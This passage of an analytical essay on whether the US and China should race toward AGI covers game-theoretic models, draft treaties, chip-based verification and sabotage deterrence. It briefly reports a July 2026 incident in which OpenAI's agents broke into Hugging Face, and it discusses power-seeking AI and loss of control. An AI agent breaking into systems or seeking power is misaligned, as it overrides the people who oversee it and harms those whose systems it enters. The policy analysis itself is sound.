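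Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026) that Jay Clayton would head a new Super Intelligence Force. The programme the Commission recommended would need money, chips and engineers, which an appointment alone doesn't provide.

Other American policies fit poorly with a race. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, and job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI. Rendall and colleagues infer from the chip sales that Washington has not consistently tried to race.

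American companies are spending enough on AI to produce many of the effects of a race without a national programme. A Chinese official worried about American AGI may not care much whether the US government or a company such as Microsoft paid for it.

### Whether China is racing

The case for American haste is much weaker if China isn't trying to reach AGI first, and the public evidence that it is trying is thin. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but such talk doesn't show that the state has a programme, let alone a secret one.

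The history of the Soviet bomb project is a better reason for suspicion. American intelligence misjudged that project, so a lack of public evidence would not have reassured anyone who knew about the mistake.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources don't support the idea that it is racing. He concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, though some of those now saying that China is racing probably believe it.

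Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to other signs that no full race was under way in 2025. Governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies published the weights of many frontier models. A government trying to reach AGI in secret would have little reason to let its companies give away their best models.

Chinese policy has also put much of its emphasis on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is largely about applying AI in industry, science and public services, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. China had about a fifth of America's known computing power in October 2025, according to cluster counts cited by Abecassis and colleagues. To match the American total, China would have needed hidden clusters with more than three times the computing power of its known ones.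 It would need far less to match a single American company, so the counts don't rule out a secret programme.

There is therefore fairly good evidence against an open national mobilisation in China, but weaker evidence against a hidden one. This evidence is also a poor guide to what China would do if the United States started a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could make China feel compelled to join one.

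### How fear of losing control changes the choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries would both choose not to race. In their model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing the risks. One of the two is certain to get AGI first. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is usually smaller. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from lost control, misuse or war.

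Each country has a 50% chance of winning if both move at the same pace. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. The left side of the formula is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. Suppose also that losing control of AI would reduce each country's payoff by 200. If acceleration brings a 5% risk of this, *c* is 10; at 15%, *c* is 30.

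| What the two countries do | 5% risk of losing control | 15% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

At a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating pays better whatever the rival does (66 against 60, and 50 against 34). At a 15% risk, it is an assurance game, because matching the rival pays better (60 against 46, and 30 against 14). The game changes at a risk of 8%, where *c* reaches 16.

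Advocates of racing would object that coming second to a hostile power is worth much less than 20. If it were worth −100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 40, and holding back together would become stable only if the risk exceeded 20%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, likewise fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

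Even in the assurance game, a country has to trust its rival. If it holds back, it loses 16 on average whatever the rival does, but it avoids the loss of 30 only if the rival also holds back. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival does the same is above 16/30, or about 53%.

Both governments must also fear the technology. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 15% and China puts it at 5%. China would accelerate whatever the United States did, and the United States would follow, because its payoff would then be 30 if it accelerated and 14 if it held back. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Convincing only one government of the danger would achieve little.

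The result also depends on assuming that two accelerating countries create no more risk than one. If the second raised the harm from 30 to 50, two accelerating countries would get 10 each, while one that held back alone would still get 14. Each would then hold back regardless of what the other did. Abraham and colleagues list added risk from a second country as a possible extension, and it matters a great deal because racing advocates often suppose that the danger will exist anyway once China races. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a separate game model to risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

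### How quickly a rival must notice

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. The game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI.

If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, the prisoner's dilemma is hard to escape. When *c* is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back together is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the minimum difference rises to 6. Holding back may well earn less, because a company with a better model usually attracts more customers.

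Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both agree to hold back, but accelerate for good if either breaks the agreement. A cheat then has an advantage for only one round. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, cheating is not worthwhile as long as

*c* > *r* × (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*),

where *r* is the chance that AGI arrives during that round. With the same numbers, *r* must be below 10/16, or 62.5%.

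A round lasts as long as one country takes to notice the other's cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any month, there is a 46% chance that one of the countries reaches it during a one-year round, which is too low to make cheating attractive. A two-year round raises the chance to 71%, which is high enough. If the monthly chance is 30%, even a three-month round is long enough to make cheating attractive.

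The threat to accelerate if another country cheats partly answers Hunter Ash, because an agreement that exposes cheating quickly doesn't need perfect enforcement. But inspections that are good enough in the early years could become too slow as AGI approaches. The threat also has to be believable, so each country would need to keep the staff and chips for a crash programme while promising not to start one.

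### Making secrecy less attractive

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways of governing dangerous technologies and looks for weaknesses in each. It starts with a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours the company had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that it predicted would be far more toxic.

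They conclude that governance below the level of the state is not enough when somebody gains more from a harmful act than they lose through others' disapproval. If a laboratory gains $5 billion by skipping a safety test and loses $1 billion from the damage to its reputation, it will skip the test. This assumes that developers weigh private rewards against social penalties. A scientist who refused to do harm would be an exception, but in a race, a laboratory gains by replacing that scientist.

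*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) tries to change developers' rewards through a consortium of states and companies. In each round of the model, a developer can share its work or keep it secret. Its payoff rises with its own capability, the shared pool of knowledge and the strength of joint enforcement. The payoff falls with rivals' capability, research costs and penalties for failing inspections.

Young's theorem gives conditions under which all the developers would cooperate indefinitely. The benefit of shared knowledge in each round must exceed the loss from punishment, and that loss must exceed the gain from working secretly. The benefit of sharing then exceeds the gain from secrecy, so developers would do better by sharing even if nobody punished anyone. These conditions therefore exclude the temptation that makes a race difficult to stop.

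The proof also leaves out free-riding, because its payoff from defecting doesn't include the free-rider's share of the pooled knowledge. In Young's payoff formula, everyone benefits from that pool whether or not they add to it, and only a small bonus depends on sharing. If shared knowledge has a weight of 1 and the bonus has Young's example value of 0.1, a free-rider keeps about 91% of the benefit. In the earlier example of ten states, exclusion worked only if outsiders got less than about 74%.

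Inspection is also less reliable than the proof requires. Young assumes that an audit catches a guilty developer 80% of the time, but uses a theorem for games in which every player sees every move. If auditors visited a guilty developer in one round out of four, they would have a 20% chance of catching it in any given round, and it would have about a 33% chance of staying hidden for five rounds.

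The practical proposals are more promising than the theorem. Developers would register the design and planned computing power of each large training run in advance, using cryptography to prove compliance without revealing their methods. Full members would share their models' weights with one another, which would make the common pool more like a club good. To become a full member, a developer would need about 20% of a leading laboratory's computing power and 80% of the best performance on standard tests. A verified violation would trigger sanctions within 72 hours, including loss of access to the shared weights.

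Losing access would hurt a member that still needed the next model much more than one that had already copied the latest weights and could improve them alone. Young concedes that a developer might train a model too small for auditors to detect and then scale it up quickly, and that the United States and China might lead rival consortia.

### Why winning might not help

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contends that the argument for racing may be self-defeating. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a government that saw its rival about to win would have a strong reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would make humans more likely to lose control of superintelligence and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the resulting situation a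 "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

Leaders may not follow this logic. Rendall and colleagues note that many politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. But a Chinese government that doubted superintelligence would have less reason to race towards it, which weakens the case for American haste.

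The risk of war would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some analysts think advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such searches, even by a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that feared for its deterrent might still put its forces on hair-trigger alert. The risk is greater because a war could already start over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

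The United States might also race and lose. China could steal its best model, or the United States could use up its lead by going faster and have no time left for safety. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the United States keeping its lead throughout the race. If the United States is a year ahead and both countries double their pace, China needs only six months to close the same gap in capability. Washington would then have half as long to pause, at a time when it might need longer.

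Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in his plan. China would have to refrain from attacking as the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. The United States would have to want a safety regime even when it no longer needed anyone's consent, and they see little sign that the current administration cares whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. A dictator in the United States could also use an American monopoly.

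Winning the race doesn't guarantee that anyone can control the resulting AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI might still fail to gain power, so this is not a forecast of catastrophe.

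Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that obedient AI would remove only one of several dangers. A government could use it to dominate others, its rivals could start a war to prevent that, and competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the overall chance 23%. If racing doubles each risk, the overall chance rises to 41%, and removing one risk by making AI perfectly obedient lowers it only to 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show how racing to solve one safety problem first could still increase the overall risk.

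Speed also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a model to be dangerous helps only if the model's developer can stop without falling too far behind. Researchers who need to study powerful systems would have less time with each one before the next replaced it.

After weighing these dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a final revision to their payoff table. They raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5 because cooperation could make AI safer and reduce the risk of war. Racing alone is worth 3, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. This is a true assurance game, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. They warn against relying on the exact values. The order matters more, and it depends on cooperation delivering the benefits they expect, which advocates of racing deny.

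Some cooperation would be worthwhile even with a rival that cheats. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or rogue Soviet warhead threatened Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think states could share methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason, and that this might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail.

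### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a different restraint. They think states can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a first strike.

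This would need less trust than a joint project, since no state would have to share its research or promise to hold back, but it would still need good intelligence. In the earlier example of covert defection, cheating stopped being worthwhile once partners had a 56% chance of catching it in time. Here rivals must both discover a project and wreck it. If they discover 75% of projects in time and wreck 70% of those, they stop 52.5%, slightly below the 56% needed.

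Cyberattacks may not do enough damage to stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such attacks have rarely had a severe effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. AI could also help developers find and fix their own weaknesses. If missiles were the only way to stop a project, deterrence would depend on a threat to bomb a nuclear power. A government might refuse to carry out that threat, or carry it out after mistaking an ordinary data centre for a secret one.

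Each side must also know what the other will not tolerate, and because AI improves gradually, there is no obvious point at which to attack. As algorithms and chips improve, a state could eventually do dangerous work without a large data centre that others could target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently. They also worry that states would train AI to fight their rivals, which might make it more likely to seek power.

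They nevertheless leave open whether states should try it, because a race also risks nuclear war, and a delay could give researchers and diplomats time to work. The threat could support a joint project by discouraging members from running covert programmes, but a country outside the project could make the same threat against the project. A coalition that excluded China would have to defend its data centres from China or persuade Beijing that it had no need to attack them.

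*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These preparations would help if China raced openly or cheated on an agreement, but might do little against a superintelligence that no government controlled.

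## Verified limits instead of a shared project: the MIRI draft treaty and AI 2040

States could also keep developing AI separately and agree limits on what each builds. They would have no common budget to divide and no shared model that a departing partner could copy. But each government would keep its own chips and researchers, so the agreement would work only if governments noticed when another broke the limits. More recent plans rely on inspecting national programmes, an approach Lilienthal's consultants distrusted in 1946. These plans either postpone a shared laboratory like MAGIC's or do without one.

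### A ceiling on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

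The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For runs in between, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Either country could therefore obstruct another country's medium-sized projects for commercial reasons.

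Unlike Miotti's draft treaty for MAGIC, this one would let businesses keep using existing models above the limit, but it would cap further training of those models at 10^23 FLOP. It also counts operations on numbers of any length, which closes the loophole in Miotti's draft. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses they judged safe.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that decides unanimously, and pay its regular budget. They could admit other powers to the council later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but ignored everyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

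Because the United States and China pay for the inspectors, other countries could free-ride only by staying out, not by joining and failing to pay. A halt is a public good, so a country outside the treaty would be safer if others stopped and could still train whatever it liked. To make joining worthwhile, the treaty treats access to chips as a club good. Members could own AI chips under inspection but could not normally sell them to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing time in member countries under the same monitoring, though the coalition could withdraw that too.

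### Counting chips

Scher and colleagues would enforce the limits mainly through chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap production so that no country built up a stockpile.

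At a declared site, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent a large training run while still allowing a chatbot to operate. Inspectors could also measure electricity use, or repeat some of the operator's reported jobs to check the results. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Controls inside the chips might eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

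Checking whether somebody is training a model is much easier than checking what people are doing with a finished one. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because, in August 2025, running existing AI models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Once models can do that, inspectors would need to see far more of what AI systems are working on.

Sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could get less intrusive inspections, which makes them obvious places to hide a covert programme. The draft also leaves a gap for small clusters, since 16 H100s would not have to be inspected. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that a cluster of this size would take two years to reach the limit on training new models. At the same rate, it would reach the limit on retraining old ones in about ten weeks.

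### Restricting research

Like MAGIC's limit, this ceiling would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. The treaty would therefore ban or control research on better training methods for general AI, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on making better AI chips. A data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and so be easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would stay legal.

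The number of researchers to monitor may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments might also pay researchers to change fields, as a centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet nuclear scientists.

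These methods would work better against companies than against governments. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview, so anyone with a secret state job would have good reason to lie. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to find.

### When a member breaks the rules

A country that suspected another could demand an explanation within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could ask the council for a "challenge inspection", which the suspected country would have to allow within 24 hours, too little time to move a large data centre.

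Under the current draft, though, the council must agree unanimously to any challenge inspection. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. But as Baruch's critics said of the Security Council, a veto wouldn't stop other powers from acting on their own. Washington and Beijing would each run their own intelligence effort and receive all the inspectors' data, and either could take the other's veto as an admission of cheating.

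Any member with credible evidence of a violation could then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These would normally begin with sanctions and could, as a last resort, include sabotaging, seizing or bombing data centres. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the two countries best able to cheat on this treaty have many.

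A member could also leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This prevents a state from joining, building up its industry and then leaving. It also makes leaving pointless for a government that wants to race, which would do better to stay and cheat.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the powers they gained over computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison convinces only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet worried enough to sign, and suggest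 starting with declarations and information exchanges and adding the limits later.

### Looking for a hidden data centre

Inspectors could start with sales records, comparing what chipmakers and distributors had sold over several years with what owners declared. Even a secret state project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But the records are least reliable for China, the country that worries Washington most. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there, compared with the equivalent of 231,000 in known Chinese clusters in 2025.

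Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the transmission lines and the heat. A government could disguise the data centre as a factory that needs as much power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant. It could bury the cables, but the digging would probably show up in satellite images. Satellites and power records are of little use for finding sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips.

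Insiders may be the best source of evidence about a secret AI project. Building a data centre takes construction crews, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might talk. The treaty would cancel secrecy clauses in their contracts, forbid reprisals and offer them and their families asylum. The asylum matters more than the ban on reprisals, because a government is unlikely to protect somebody who has just exposed its secret project. Some insiders may also come forward because the project frightens them.

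Scher and colleagues would look for the largest sites first. Inspectors would be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest clusters would take up to two years. The treaty text gives members 120 days to find and consolidate them all, so one of the deadlines would have to change.

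Combining detection methods can make up for weaknesses in each. If four methods each have a 25% chance of finding a hidden project, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68%, which is above the 56% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. But a capable government would try to defeat several methods at once, for instance by putting smuggled chips in a closed military area with its own power station. The real chance might then be much closer to 25%.

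The United States could start improving these odds without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without those countries' help. It also wants government and industry to build a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify.

### How long a cheat would need

Breakout time depends on how many chips the cheat has and how much computation a dangerous model requires. Nobody knows the second figure, so the table uses 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's coalition plan. The estimates of how easily inspectors could find the chips come from Scher and colleagues, as does the assumed chip speed, which is about two and a half times the speed used in the earlier table for MAGIC. The last column shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model if algorithms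 had improved threefold a year for three years.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | How easily inspectors could find them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Time for the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years | 14 months |
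| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 4 months | 320 years | 12 years |
| 16 | With difficulty | 2 years | 2,000 years | 74 years |

At first, only a huge data centre could reach 10^27 FLOP in a useful time, and inspectors could easily find it. After three years of better algorithms, 1,000 chips could do the same work in 14 months, and nobody is sure that inspectors could find so few. An agreement could therefore become unsafe even if nobody built another data centre.

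Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required about sevenfold. Another jump like that would cut the four months in the table to about 16 days, and other governments might not hear of it until somebody had used it. The research ban aims to prevent such jumps, but it is also the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check.

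A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre and starting a training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in use makes this kind of breakout quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because safe uses of AI are valuable and they are optimistic about verification and enforcement.

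A state that has chips but no data centre to run them in falls in between. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve. Satellite images could show the construction, so the other states would have months to respond.

### Ending the limits with a joint project

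Scher and colleagues intend the halt to be temporary. Before lifting it, they would want alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, to have a years-long record of success. They would also want experts to agree that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and governments to have strong controls on misuse. Their last suggested condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. As in *A Narrow Path*, states would have kept a difficult agreement for years before building anything together.

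*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits and gives only lukewarm support to this one. It grades each condition on whether it tracks the real risk, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, how easily states could verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. It gives the most weight to tracking the risk, followed by sovereignty.

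| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the risk | Preserves sovereignty | Verifiable | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and public preparedness have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |

A joint project would ease the pressure to race, but its developers would still have to decide when to go faster. The high grade for verification also seems too high. Anyone could see whether the project existed, but it would be as hard to judge whether it was being careful enough as to judge any other safety question.

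The paper recommends a five-year agreement instead. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions under which development could safely resume, and the parties would then accept or reject them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A government that wanted to race could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the limits to end.

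The paper would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, a period based on how quickly an outsider might build a data centre. This is much more lenient than the MIRI draft, which requires a year's notice and disarms the state before it leaves. A lenient clause makes governments more willing to sign, but it also means each would have to be ready to race within four months.

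A joint project might be easier to start after a halt than before one. Inspectors would already know where most of the chips were, and no country would have much of a lead to protect. But the project's model would still be worth stealing, and members would have to trust one another with it for the first time.

### Plan A: many developers and no secrets

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal that delays it until 2040. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. It presents the new plan, called "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list, and Kokotajlo made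 the same distinction in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Plan A has no shared laboratory. Companies in several countries keep building AI, and the plan is meant to bring more of them near the frontier. Governments monitor nearly all computing used for AI, and developers have to publish their research methods. The participating governments form a Consortium, which serves mainly as a forum for debating what developers may do. In the story, it rules that AI released to the public should be bad at AI research, extends inspection to robots, and at one point pauses progress altogether.

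The story illustrates the process with an episode in 2031, when a Chinese company has early success with AI that keeps learning while it works. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests, because a model could gain new abilities after passing them. Researchers around the world notice the published result. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout, and Xi agrees to ban such methods if the United States does too.

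AI 2040 aims to make secret defection slow by keeping legal AI dependent on chips. Because a covert programme can copy published algorithms but not data centres, the plan lets legal computing power grow and holds back improvements in algorithms. Its median estimate is that a covert programme would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is more than all the known American clusters combined had in October 2025. But the plan eventually allows up to 100 billion H100 equivalents for ordinary monitored use, about 67,000 times as many, so the covert programme would be far behind.

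That reassurance holds only if the danger depends on relative size. Scher and colleagues argue that it depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A small programme might not threaten the balance of power in most years. But if somebody discovered how to build superintelligence with a million chips, the number of chips everyone else had would matter little.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with open defection. Each country puts its newest computers where the other could destroy them. If one side left the deal to race, the other could destroy the chips it needed, but would expect to lose its own in return. The authors consider a collapse of the deal a bigger risk than a covert programme. They call their estimates of covert programmes a best guess, and *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* lists the subject as needing more research.

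### Letting others catch up

Plan A treats most free-riding as a benefit. If a Canadian or Chinese company can read how an American one trains its models, no country needs to fear that a rival will suddenly dominate it, and no single company or government gains as much power. The United States gives up much of its lead and in return gets an agreement its rivals have more reason to keep.

Free-riding could still affect who pays for research. A company has less reason to spend billions on a better training method if its competitors can read about it the same week. The authors would welcome that, since they want algorithms to improve slowly. But companies would also spend less on safety research that gives them a commercial advantage, so governments might have to make up the difference.

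The free-rider that matters is a country that refuses inspection but still reads the published research. Plan A can't withhold ideas from such a country, so it depends on withholding chips, as the MIRI treaty does. Openness would also make a collapse more dangerous because, as one reader pointed out, dozens of laboratories might then be able to build superintelligence, rather than only one or two.

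A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the deal while running a covert programme, because even if the programme failed, the deal would have slowed the United States. Another reader replied to this kind of worry that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to cheat. Fear makes very reckless cheating less likely, but not small violations. A frightened government might ask for a lower limit and then go a little above it, because being slightly ahead of its rival would still bring an advantage.

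### Objections to the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's computers, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the story of the Chinese company, the outcome depends on how much pressure each leader can apply. Trade treaties have dispute procedures so that the stronger side doesn't win every time. The essay argues that neither government is likely to put its economy at a rival's mercy without such procedures. It adds that they would be hard to design, because any voting system that suited Washington would probably displease Beijing.

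One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed one. He argued that even without a better system, open research and the threat to computers would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. The story also has the Consortium make sensible decisions throughout, though nothing in the Consortium's design guarantees that it would.

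The essay also argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Each side might also destroy computers for reasons unrelated to that danger. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, Beijing could gain by wrecking both countries' chips. An unstable president might do it on impulse. Inspectors could give better warning of a secret training run, but they couldn't remove these other motives.

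The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident government may not think it needs an extremely intrusive agreement to avoid defeat. The reply was that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But each country would then want to sign only when it was behind, and they can't both be behind. The best moment to sign might be when neither was sure who was ahead.

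Of the objections to AI 2040, surveillance would affect ordinary people most. Inspectors would be able to read what passes through the monitored chips, and AI 2040 predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI. Only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, about one millionth of the eventual total, would come with a guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations. Another 100 million would come with a partial guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced models with public weights, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running a powerful model on their own computers.

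The author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on public weights and with much more private use. He also thought the alternatives would bring worse surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would know less about it. Another reader answered that governments able to carry out Plan A could always drop the privacy protections, and would probably prefer to. This is a serious weakness, because the plan lets each superpower punish the other for racing but gives citizens no comparable way to punish a government that reads their conversations.

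Others object to publishing the research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader feared that open exchange would produce a method so efficient that controls on data centres could not contain it. He wanted governments to restrict who could learn about advanced AI and to punish those who shared that knowledge. The authors replied that Plan A does try to slow the development of algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would know about the efficient method and could use it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and small countries, but not from the two states most able to run a covert programme.

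Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, warns that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder", meaning far more chips than the world would otherwise need, which developers could quickly turn to AI research if the deal collapsed. AI 2040 suggests studying a version that limits chips instead of algorithms. One participant in the discussion thought heavy limits on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. Such limits would also be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms, because inspectors can count chips. However, a covert programme with 100,000 chips would matter much more if there were fewer legal chips. The choice therefore depends on whether a secret programme or an open collapse is the greater danger. AI 2040 considers collapse the greater danger, which favours limiting chips.

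## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026: what rivals have agreed to

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to any of the plans described so far. In 2026 they made a much smaller agreement to talk about AI and to warn each other when it goes wrong.

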